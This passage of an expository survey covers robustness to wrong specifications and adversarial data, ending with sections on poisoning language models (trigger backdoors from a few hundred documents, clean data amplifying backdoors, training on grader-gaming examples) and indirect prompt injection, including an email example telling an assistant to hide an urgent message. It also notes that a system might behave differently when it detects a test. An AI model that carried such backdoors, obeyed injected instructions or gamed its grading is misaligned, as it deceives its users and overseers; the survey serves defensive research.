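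When Zhou and colleagues weakened the specifications for 26 test problems, Clouseau failed to find the fault within the time limit in 7 of them. In the other 19, it needed 1.9 times as many runs on average. The largest increase was in a test for leaks of secret data, which went from 15.4 runs to 115.4, or 7.5 times as many. But the best existing handwritten generator needed about 11,294 runs to find the same fault, so even the weakened specification was far better than none.

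This result applies only to incomplete specifications. The experiment did not include specifications with false statements, which could steer the tool away from the fault altogether.

### When assumptions about the environment fail

Researchers can limit the damage from one kind of error, a false assumption about the environment. Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller, such as one for air traffic, from a specification instead of from data. The specification usually has the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold". Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, explain why this form is risky. Suppose a controller must serve every plane on time, on the assumption that fewer than 100 arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the assumption is false, so the controller satisfies the specification even if it stops serving planes altogether.

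A system may even cause an assumption to fail. In another example, a system must grant each request one step after it arrives. The assumptions are that requests never stop coming and that nobody repeats a request before getting an answer. If the system never grants anything, its users must either repeat a request or stop asking. Either way an assumption fails, so the system meets its specification without granting a single request.

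Robust synthesis requires small failures of the assumptions to cause only small failures of the guarantees, much like the smoothness of a learning-augmented algorithm. Researchers have defined "small" in several ways:

- Limit the ratio. With a ratio of 2, if the assumptions fail in three time steps, the guarantees may fail in at most six. Bloem and colleagues point out that this works only for requirements whose violations the system can count. "Every plane eventually lands" isn't one, because a plane that is still circling might land later.
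- Tolerate a set number of failures. The guarantees must hold in full if the assumptions fail at most k times between recovery periods of sufficient length. *DCSYNTH* (2017) includes a variant in which they must hold as long as no period of length b has contained more than k failures.
- Require recovery. Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, present a tool whose controllers fail only a finite number of times if the assumptions fail only a finite number of times. This sets no limit on how many times that is, so a single overload could delay a thousand planes.

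*Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann, 2022) uses a logic with five degrees of truth. A condition that should always hold may hold at every step, at all but finitely many steps, infinitely often, at least once, or never. The specification is fully true only if the guarantee reaches at least the same degree as the assumption. For example, suppose the assumption is that overloads never occur and the guarantee is that service is never late. If overloads occur on only three days, late service must also eventually stop.

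Nayak and colleagues also improve on controllers that aim only for the best result they can force in the worst case. Their controller detects when the environment's moves make a higher degree possible, and then aims for that degree. In the worst case, the time needed to build it grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, as in ordinary synthesis. If a specification of length n took exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, that would be about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6.

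All these methods assume that the guarantees are right. If planes should land in order of arrival but the designer specified order of size, a robust controller will enforce the wrong order as reliably as it can.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Potential-based bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, so they do not correct mistakes in the original reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses those mistakes by treating the reward the designer wrote as evidence about the reward the designer wanted. The method assumes that the designer chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment but may not have considered other environments.

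Let w be a possible true reward and s the stated one. Let V(w, s) be the total that w would pay for the robot's behaviour in the training environment when the robot follows s. The probability of w is then proportional to

P(w) × e^(βV(w, s)) / Σ e^(βV(w, s′)),

where P(w) is the prior, the sum covers every reward s′ that the designer could have written, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards.

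For example, suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step. The extra penalty is either 0 or 2 for each grass square and either 0 or 10 for each lava square, which gives four possible reward functions. They are equally likely at first, and β is 1. The training map has no lava, only a direct route of four steps, two of them on grass, and a detour of six steps on dirt. The designer forgets about lava and sets the penalties at 2 for grass and 0 for lava, so the robot takes the detour.

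If the true grass penalty is 2, the detour is worth −6 and the direct route −8. Of the four rewards the designer could have written, two lead to the detour and two to the direct route, so the fraction in the formula is e⁻⁶/(2e⁻⁶ + 2e⁻⁸), or 0.44. If the true grass penalty is 0, the direct route is worth −4 and the fraction is 0.06.

| True penalty for grass | True penalty for lava | Probability before | Probability after |
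|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The robot is now 88% sure that the designer wants it to avoid grass, because otherwise the detour would have been pointless. But it still puts the probability that lava is harmful at 50%, since the stated penalty of 0 had no effect in training.

Suppose the robot has to choose between a four-step shortcut across one lava square and an eight-step route on dirt. A robot that takes the stated reward literally expects a penalty of 4 for the shortcut, so it drives into the lava. The other robot expects a penalty of 4 + 0.5 × 10, or 9, so it takes the dirt route.

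That choice depends on the prior. If the robot had started with only a 10% chance that lava was harmful, the expected penalty for the shortcut would have been 5 and it would have crossed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by sampling possible rewards and planning for the worst of them, so the robot goes round if any reward in the sample penalises lava. They acknowledge that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

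The method gives little protection against mistakes that the designer had a chance to notice. If the training had included the same lava shortcut, a designer who wanted to avoid lava would have seen the robot drive through it. The method would therefore lower the probability that lava is harmful from 50% to about 1 in 400, and the robot would cross. It would do so even if lava was harmful and the designer hadn't been watching.

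In simulated grid worlds, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that followed the stated reward literally. This was true even when the robot had no direct indicator of lava and had to rely on raw sensor readings. The method performed worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The method requires the robot to know the training environment and to assign some prior probability to the true reward or something close to it. The robot must also compute how it would behave under many different rewards, which is slow for complex tasks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that they treat the designer's errors as random, whereas real designers may repeat the same kind of error.

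### The dispute over proofs of safety

Some researchers want developers of powerful AI systems to prove that their systems are safe, which makes the quality of specifications much more important. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof can instead show that the probability of failure is below some limit.

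The main argument for proofs over tests is that tests can find failures but can't show that there are none. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users got round its safeguards within a day. An attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. A proof covers every case the world model allows, including those nobody thought to try.

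One objection is that a proof moves the risk into the specification and the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves describe how hard it is to define harm. If a designer substitutes something easier to measure, a system may satisfy the substitute in ways that cause harm, as the message system did by removing labels. A British government programme that funds this kind of work also accepts the point. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that as verification expands, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

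Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The CLEVER audit gives this some support, because the reviewers could find 80 errors only by reading precise statements. But it also shows that explicit assumptions can still be wrong, since the benchmark was published before anyone noticed those errors.

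They also reply that a proof can take uncertainty about the world model into account. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will do so in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99% if ε is 1 in 100,000 but only 37% if ε is 1 in 1,000. The calculation doesn't cover errors in the specification, and someone still has to justify the value of ε.

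Another reply is to limit proofs to properties that people can specify well. Engineers already do this for collision avoidance in robots and for medical device software. This seems the strongest reply, but it leaves out general-purpose assistants, for which harm is hardest to define. For wider uses, Ammann's programme is funding tools that help people express what they want and show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

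*SWE-PROOF* suggests that the objection is a reason to spend more effort on specifications, not to give up on proofs. When the model had a correct specification, requiring a proof lowered its average success rate only from 95.1% to 94.2%. When the model wrote its own specification, proofs were nearly as easy to obtain, but they often covered only part of what the user had asked for.

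## Bounding the damage from malicious contributors

A method that copes well with mistaken information may fail against an adversary, who can adapt to the learner. No learner can prevent all such harm, but a designer can often work out how much harm an adversary can do with a given share of the data.

### Random, malicious and nasty noise

Suppose an app learns to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones using reports from the public, each with a photo and a label. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, describe three ways in which a fraction η of the reports can be bad:

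- Random errors. Every label has the same probability η of being wrong.
- Malicious noise. Chance selects each report with probability η, and the adversary can replace the selected reports with any photos and labels she likes.
- Nasty noise. The adversary sees all the reports and then chooses which ones to replace, up to about a fraction η of them.

Random errors do the least harm. If 40% of the labels are wrong at random, about 60% of the reports on each species will still be right, so with enough reports the learner can go by the majority.

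With malicious noise, more data can't bring the error down to zero. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the corruption fraction reaches ε/(1 + ε). For an error of 10%, that is one report in 11, or about 9%. The proof constructs two situations that require different answers but produce the same data:

1. A brown species makes up 10% of the mushrooms that people find. The learner knows the right label for every other species but not for this one.
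2. Suppose the brown species is edible. Out of 1,100 reports, the adversary gets to replace about 100. The other 1,000 include about 100 photos of the brown species, labelled edible. She sends 100 photos of it labelled poisonous.
3. Now suppose it is poisonous. The honest reports include about 100 photos of it labelled poisonous, and she sends 100 labelled edible.
4. Either way, the learner gets 900 reports on other species and 100 reports for each answer on the brown one.

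Since the learner can't tell these situations apart, in at least one of them it has at least an even chance of choosing the wrong answer. It is then wrong about every brown mushroom, an error of 10%. A million reports would contain the same proportions, so they wouldn't help. An adversary who controls a larger share of the reports can do the same and make its remaining reports honest. The proof requires only two hypotheses that agree on one kind of example and disagree on another, so it applies to almost any learning problem.

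Nasty noise is worse because the adversary can also remove honest evidence. Suppose the brown species makes up 20% of 1,000 reports, and the adversary may change 100 reports. She reverses the label on half of the 200 brown photos, which again leaves 100 reports for each answer. She has caused an error of 20% by corrupting 10% of the data.

A learner can lower these limits by answering at random. If it tosses a coin for each brown mushroom, it gets about half of them wrong in both situations, instead of all of them in one. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, works out the lowest error that random answers can achieve. The table gives the limits at a corruption fraction of 10% for learners that must cope with any distribution of examples.

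| Type of noise | Limit with fixed answers | Limit with random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η), or 11.1% | Half of that, or 5.6% |
| Nasty | 2η, or 20% | 1.5η, or 15% |

Someone about to eat the mushroom would be better off if the app reported "unknown" than if it guessed at random.

These limits also concern the average over all mushrooms, but an adversary may care about only one. *Agnostic Learning Under Targeted Poisoning* considers adversaries who corrupt a fraction η of the examples to cause a mistake on a particular test case. Even when some hypothesis fits all the honest data, the best possible error on that test case is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible the available hypotheses are, and is the largest number of examples they can label in every possible combination. If d is 10, corrupting 1% of the data can produce an error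 on the order of 10% on the chosen case.

### Whether nasty noise is harder to handle

A learner with unlimited computing time can search for the hypothesis that agrees with the most reports, and its error will be of order η under both malicious and nasty noise. Real learners have limited time, so Blanc and colleagues asked whether a fast learner that copes with malicious noise can be turned into one that copes with nasty noise.

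If learners must work for every distribution of examples, a fast learner with an error of e under malicious noise can be turned into a fast learner with an error of at most 1.01(e(1 − η) + η) under nasty noise, where η is the corruption fraction. When η is 10%, a learner at the malicious limit of 11.1% becomes one with an error of 20.2%, almost exactly the nasty limit for fixed answers.

If the learner only has to work for one known distribution, the gap can be as large as we like. For example, a fast learner can solve some problems despite malicious noise, but no fast learner can reach 51% accuracy on those problems when an adversary controls a thousandth as much data and can choose which examples to replace. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptography does. Blanc and colleagues built these problems from cryptographic tools, so they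 are weak evidence about ordinary tasks.

The gap shrinks to a factor of two for learners that ignore contradictions. Adding the same photo once as edible and once as poisonous doesn't change such a learner's answers. An adversary with nasty noise needs one corruption to replace an honest report. An adversary who can only add reports needs two to get the same effect, one to contradict the honest report and one with the content she wants. So if such a learner tolerates 10% malicious noise, a version of it tolerates just under 5% nasty noise.

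Trained models are usually compared by testing them on examples held back from training. Nasty noise also undermines this test, because the adversary saw those examples too and may have corrupted them to favour a bad model. Blanc and colleagues prove that a learner can still increase its probability of success, but the method is much more delicate.

An adversary who can only add examples gains little from seeing the data first if the learner collects more data than it needs and runs its program on a random subset. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that answers yes if the number of positive examples is divisible by 100. Someone who sees the data can force a yes by adding a few positives, but they can't predict exactly how many positives a random subset will contain. Programs that use the data only to estimate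 averages don't need this protection.

### Comparing contributors

The proof of Kearns and Li's limit depends on the learner not knowing who sent each report. Suppose instead that 11 named people send 100 reports each, and one of them is the adversary. The other ten each send about ten photos of the brown species, all labelled edible, while she sends 100, all labelled poisonous. The learner can detect that her reports differ from everyone else's and leave them out. If she sends only ten brown photos to avoid standing out, honest reports of that species outnumber hers by about ten to one.

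*Robustness and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Konstantinov, 2022) shows that learning from several sources can succeed even if an adversary corrupts some of them in the worst possible way. Comparing sources with one another works only if most are honest and the honest ones describe the same sort of data. An honest contributor who lives where brown mushrooms are common may look as suspicious as the adversary. Each source must also send enough examples to compare. If everyone sends only one report, knowing who sent each one doesn't help, and the limit for pooled data applies again.

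Dekel and Shamir limit each teacher's influence without trying to decide who is honest. They use a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary that depends only on the examples close to it or on the wrong side. A teacher who mislabels examples will have many on the wrong side, and so an unusually large average influence per example. The method therefore keeps each teacher's average close to the overall average, with a looser limit for teachers with few examples, whose averages vary more by chance.

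With 1,000 examples, 40 teachers of whom ten are malicious, and a tolerance setting of 3, there is at least a 93% chance that the limit doesn't restrict any of the 30 good teachers. But the guarantee against the malicious ones is weak at this size, because the new bound on the damage they can do is at least 80% of the bound for an ordinary support vector machine. With 100,000 examples and a tolerance of 15, the part of the new bound that sets this minimum falls to 40% of the old bound. The analysis also assumes that examples are assigned to teachers at random, whereas the search-engine users in Dekel and Shamir's example choose what to click on.

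### Errors in explanations

Some contributors explain their labels, and the explanations can be wrong too. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) studies a method in which the learner labels each new example and points to an earlier example it considers similar. If the label is wrong, the annotator gives the right one and names a feature that separates the two examples. For instance, if the learner calls a zebra a horse, the annotator might give the label "zebra" and the feature "stripes".

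A perfect annotator makes learning fast. If the examples fall into m groups, the learner makes on the order of m² mistakes, however many features there are. But a single bad explanation can permanently ruin a rule. If an annotator once names "standing in water" as the difference between a horse and a zebra, the learner will never again recognise a horse in a river.

Dasgupta and Sabato's algorithm changes a rule only after the annotator has named the same feature more than s times, where s is the largest number of bad explanations that could agree with each other. It also deletes rules that have collected too many conditions, since these probably began with a bad example. If there are at most k exceptions in total, the number of mistakes is at most

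(m + k)((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2).

For ten groups, this bound is 110 mistakes with no exceptions. It rises to 375 with five unrelated exceptions (s = 1), and to 915 with five that all name the same false feature. Coordinated errors do more harm than unrelated ones, but the learner still recovers. Without this protection, the learner could treat every exception as correct and invent extra groups to explain it. With 1,000 features, five exceptions could then require up to 5,010 groups, and the learner could make on the order of 25 million mistakes.

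The user has to supply limits on m, k and s in advance. The bound also grows with the square of k, so it becomes useless if exceptions keep arriving at a steady rate. Dasgupta and Sabato give a separate algorithm for that case, but it requires the examples to arrive at random.

### Learning with a dishonest majority

None of these methods would help if most of the data came from adversaries. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) addresses this case with an algorithm that makes each decision for a particular user, rather than looking for one answer that suits everyone. Its guarantee covers only the total loss of the honest users, compared with the best single expert for them, and the algorithm achieves this without identifying them.

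For example, suppose an online marketplace has many possible rules for recommending a seller, and each rule counts as an expert. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every rule an overall weight, as in Hedge.
2. For each rule and user, keep a second number between 0 and 1, which says how far to apply the rule to that user.
3. When a user arrives, choose a rule with probability proportional to the product of these two numbers.
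4. When the user reports how well each rule would have done, update the rule's overall weight, but only to the extent that the rule applied to this user.
5. Raise the second number if applying the rule to this user increases the rule's weight, and lower it otherwise.

If dishonest users give a good rule terrible reviews, the algorithm stops applying the rule to those users, so their reviews no longer reduce its weight. If they praise a bad rule, its weight rises, but honest users soon report poor results and the algorithm stops applying the rule to honest users.

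In the proof, the best rule for the honest users gains almost as much weight as it would if the algorithm applied it only to them. But the ordinary regret bound prevents any rule from beating the algorithm by much over the rounds in which that rule applies. The honest users therefore can't do much worse than their best rule.

Suppose there are a million rules and 10,000 users who make 100 decisions each, and only 1,000 of the users are honest. If we leave out constant factors and a smaller term, an honest user learning alone would have a regret of about 37. If the honest users knew each other and pooled their reports, each would have a regret of about 1.2. With Christiano's algorithm, each would have a regret of about 15.

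This doesn't contradict Kearns and Li's limit, because the algorithm also learns from each honest user's own results. A user who makes only one purchase has no earlier results to learn from, and so gets little protection. Like any regret bound, the guarantee is relative to the best available rule, so the algorithm can still do badly if every available rule does.

### False identities

An attacker can often register under many names. Weighting by source handles ordinary repetition but fails if the names look unrelated. The table shows how much extra names help the attacker against each method.

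| Method | Main assumptions | What an attacker gains from extra names |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing sources (Konstantinov) | Most sources are honest and send many examples | Enough names to make the dishonest sources a majority |
| Limiting influence (Dekel and Shamir) | Good teachers supply most of the data, and malicious ones can't see it | Escape from the limit, which at a tolerance of 3 never affects names with nine or fewer examples |
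| Waiting for repeated explanations (Dasgupta and Sabato) | Bad explanations rarely agree | If several accounts can annotate, enough repetitions of one false feature to change a rule |
| Learning where each rule applies (Christiano) | Honest users report truthfully and make many decisions | A slow rise in regret, from about 15 to 21 if the honest share falls from 10% to 1% |

Links between users, such as friendships, give better protection. *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) proves that the extra regret per honest user over k decisions is at most about √(kb), where b is the chance that a random link from an honest user leads to a dishonest one. Without the links, b would be the share of users who are dishonest. If that share is 30% but only 1% of honest users' links lead to dishonest accounts, √b falls from 0.55 to 0.1, so the bound can be useful even after a single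 decision.

An attacker can create a million accounts and link them to each other without changing b. She can raise b only by persuading honest people to accept her links. This protection will therefore be much weaker on a service where people accept requests from strangers.

### True examples that mislead

Checking that every label is correct would stop many of these attacks, but an adversary can also do harm with correctly labelled examples. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026), an adversary sees n honest examples drawn at random, then adds her own, all correctly labelled. The learner receives all the examples in random order, and its score is its error on new honest examples.

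Without an adversary, the best learners have an expected error of order d/n. If d is 10 and n is 10,000, this is 0.1%, leaving out constant factors. Larsen and colleagues show that added examples can spoil all the known learners of this kind:

- The one-inclusion graph algorithm can have an error of 25% when the adversary adds as many examples as there were to begin with, even if d is only 1.
- Learners that train models on different subsets and take a majority vote can have an error of order (d/n) ln(n/d), or 0.7% in this case. The best-known ones, including bagging, need only a constant number of added examples to lose their advantage.

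The one-inclusion graph algorithm fails so badly because it relies on symmetry. If all the examples, including the new one to be predicted, come from the same random source, the new one is equally likely to be any member of the collection. The algorithm is designed to be wrong about only a few members, so it is seldom wrong about the new one. Once the adversary has added examples chosen in response to the honest ones, this symmetry is lost, and the few members the algorithm gets wrong can often include the new example.

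Empirical risk minimisation, a simpler learner, keeps its guarantee under attack. It chooses any hypothesis that fits all the examples, and there is always at least one because the true hypothesis fits every correctly labelled example. The chosen hypothesis must also fit the n honest examples, and with enough of those, every hypothesis that fits them is likely to have a low error. The expected error is at most of order (d/n) ln(n/d), however many examples the adversary adds. The voting learners do no worse than this under attack, so a user who chooses them loses little more than their advantage on clean data.

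The adversary has to see the honest examples to do this damage. If she chooses hers without seeing them, the one-inclusion graph algorithm again achieves an error of order d/n. Keeping the honest examples private may be a better defence than training on a random subset, because the known proofs for subsets require so much extra data that it would cancel the benefit.

### What bagging does protect against

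Bagging does much better when the training data are clean and the adversary alters the inputs after training, for example by slightly changing the pixels of a photo. The learner knows which changes are possible and must give the right answer for all of them. A single model trained to handle every altered version of the training examples can still fail on new examples, even when d is 1.

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently prove that a majority vote of such models works. If some hypothesis handles all the alterations, the number of examples needed is proportional to d, as in ordinary learning. The previous bound could grow exponentially with d.

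Hanneke and Shaeiri's version trains a model on every possible subset of the training examples and combines the models in an equally weighted vote. Each model is correct on the altered versions of examples it was trained on, so it can err only on examples its subset left out. By counting subsets, they prove that if each example in turn is withheld from the vote, the vote is wrong on at most 60d of them. For d = 10 and 100,000 examples, that is an error rate of at most 0.6%.

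In practice the learner would train models on randomly chosen subsets, but it may still need to train many models. Montasser constructs problems with d = 10 for which a learner that trains fewer than 2,047 models has at least a one-in-three chance of an error above 20%, no matter how much data it has. Many ordinary kinds of model require far fewer. Both papers' guarantees rely on random training examples, so they don't cover an adversary who adds her own.

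### Learners that may abstain

Some simple problems become impossible to learn if an adversary can add correctly labeled examples chosen to cause a mistake on one particular test case. One is finding a straight line that separates two classes of points in a plane, unless there is a gap between the classes. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) shows that much more is possible if the learner may abstain and is scored over a long series of cases.

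In one model, the learner gets T examples one at a time. Some come from a fixed distribution, and an adversary injects the rest. The learner predicts a label or abstains, and then sees the correct label. It never finds out whether the example was injected. Every wrong prediction counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the example came from the distribution.

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor that guesses which way a program will branch so that it can start work early. The processor can also wait, and on an injected input waiting makes it no slower than a processor that never guesses. The scoring suits applications like this one, but it would be too lenient for an app that pays an expert to check every doubtful mushroom, because an attacker could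 run up the bill.

A learner that knows the distribution of genuine examples can limit both its mistakes and its abstentions on those examples. Blanchard and colleagues' algorithm keeps track of the hypotheses that still fit, and measures how many random examples they could still label in every possible way. For each new example, it calculates how much each answer would reduce this measure. If neither would reduce it much, the algorithm abstains. Otherwise it predicts the answer that leaves the measure larger, so every mistake reduces the measure by at least a quarter. With d = 1 and a million examples, the algorithm makes at most 48 mistakes, and on average it abstains on at most two genuine examples.

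If the learner doesn't know the distribution, its errors must grow at least in proportion to √T, even when d is 1. Edelman and Goel prove this with a tree in which every node has many children. The correct hypothesis is a path from the root to a leaf, and the learner has to say whether each node it sees is on the path. For 10,000 examples, the argument runs as follows:

1. Divide the examples into 100 blocks of 100. In each block, show random children of one node on the path, moving one step further down the tree with each block. Each node has 100 children to show, only one of which is on the path.
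2. Choose one block at random to be genuine. The adversary injects all the others. The blocks look alike, so the learner can't tell which is genuine.
3. If the learner abstains, there is a 1% chance that the example was genuine and the abstention counts.
4. If it predicts "not on the path", there is a 1% chance that it is wrong, until the right child has appeared in that block.
5. What it learns in one block doesn't help in the next, which shows the children of a different node.

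A learner that always predicts "not on the path" until it sees the right child makes a mistake in about 63 of the 100 blocks. Abstaining every time incurs a penalty of 100 on average, and mixing the two strategies is no better than predicting alone. A learner that knew the distribution would recognise the genuine block and could abstain without penalty in all the others.

Blanchard and colleagues show that a learner can match this lower bound up to a constant factor if the adversary fixes all her examples in advance. The learner makes on the order of T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) abstentions on genuine examples, where the user chooses α. With d = 1 and a million examples, α = 1/2 gives about 1,000 of each. A user who wants fewer mistakes could choose α = 1/4, which gives about 32 mistakes and 32,000 abstentions. Much the same guarantee holds if the learner doesn't see the correct label after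 abstaining.

The guarantees are weaker against an adversary who reacts to the learner's answers. For a straight line in a plane, Blanchard and colleagues' bound for this case contains a term that exceeds a million after a million examples, so the bound is uninformative at that point. Edelman and Goel's bound for the same problem is of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 errors in a million examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. It grows faster with T than Blanchard and colleagues' bound but is more useful for a million examples.

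## Protecting language models that read untrusted text and data

An attacker can plant documents in a language model's training data, much of which comes from the public web, or hide text in a web page, email or file that the model reads while it works. Planted documents resemble the poisoned examples in the last section, except that the corruption fraction is a poor measure of the danger. Hidden text is harder to defend against because it arrives in the same prompt as the user's instructions.

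### Poisoned training data

If an attacker had to write 0.1% of the training data, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models require more poisoned text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document began as ordinary text and turned to gibberish after a trigger phrase, in order to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the trigger does.

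The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

This is compatible with the limits in the last section, most of which concern average error. The trigger almost never occurs in honest text, so even a large number of honest documents provides hardly any evidence about what should follow it. The backdoor also leaves the model's ordinary behaviour intact, so a standard test is unlikely to find it.

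Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

All these backdoors were simple, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. The team did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. The figure of 250 may therefore be too low for an attack on a finished assistant.

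Adding clean data can also make poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pass on traits to another copy of itself through data that seem unrelated to those traits. A second copy, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The trained copy now answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

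Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always occurs together with the task of continuing a list, so training could link the German to either. It favours the task, which makes up most of each example, and the German then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the only candidate. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears in conversations with the trigger is

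L = 1/(1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)),

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With 5,000 poisoned examples and their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), it stays at 0.03.

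The effect extends to more worrying traits. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming the way its work was graded, each with a system prompt asking for that behavior. Under that prompt, the share of its answers to general questions that were misaligned rose from 4.3% before training to 6.7% after. When clean examples made up 80% of a training set of the same size, the share after training was 15.7%.

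A developer checking whether a data set is safe should therefore also test it mixed with clean examples of the same task. Removing the names from all the prompts eliminated the German answers in all nine settings that Clarke and colleagues tried. This suggests that it may help to remove anything that identifies an example's source before combining data sets, though they have not tested that as a defence. Their language experiments used two small models, and one, Gemma-3-4b, learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

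### Instructions and evidence in one channel

An attacker who controls a document can put false claims or instructions in it. Researchers call planting instructions this way indirect prompt injection. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise her email after a stranger has sent her a message telling the assistant to mark an urgent email as read and leave it out of the summary. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) explains that these attacks are possible because language models have no inherent way to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted content in the same prompt.

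A language model should heed some outside input, because the operator can delegate authority to its source. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a permission checker whose decisions the operator has told the assistant to enforce. A document does not gain this authority merely by claiming to contain an authoritative decision.

False claims can mislead a model even when it can recognise them as false. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, asked models to judge proposed answers and, in separate trials, to solve the same problems with those answers in the prompt. On a set of logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when judging them. A designer who relies on a model to check claims should run the check as a separate step and delete whatever fails.

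Seeing an outside answer also weakens a model's confidence in its own answer. In arithmetic tests, Kawada and Kellis found that models in effect raised their original odds to a power between 0.20 and 0.65, whereas Bayes' rule uses a power of 1. At a power of 0.4, odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the right answer shrink to about 6 to 1, even before counting the proposed answer as evidence.

### How often attacks succeed

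*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models with embedded instructions. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the model carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. The contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, so a single attempt would probably succeed less often in practice.

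Real attackers, however, can try repeatedly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, especially strong attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of 100 would have succeeded 99% of the time, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others. The single-attempt rate is also about nine times the same model's rate in the competition, so a success rate depends on the attackers as well as the model.

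An attack's success also depends on the channel it arrives through. In *LivePI* (2026), attacks by email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model, while those in group chats succeeded against every model, probably because the software around the models treats chat messages as instructions. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) placed attacks in the files, settings and program output that models read during 40 long computing tasks. Success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across 19 models and averaged 19.6%. The average includes models as old as GPT-3.5, so it is weak evidence about the best current ones.

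Newer models do better on the established tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, and OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Results from different developers are still hard to compare. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that Gray Swan's automated attacker learned its methods against Claude models, so it may be less effective against others.

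### Answering from each document separately

One defence comes with a proof. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, designed it for systems that search for documents and answer from them. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Put each document in a separate prompt with the question.
2. Collect one answer per document, and discard any that say "I don't know".
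3. Take a majority vote.

A malicious document never appears in the same prompt as a reliable one, so it can corrupt only the answer the model generates from it, whether the document contains false information or an instruction.

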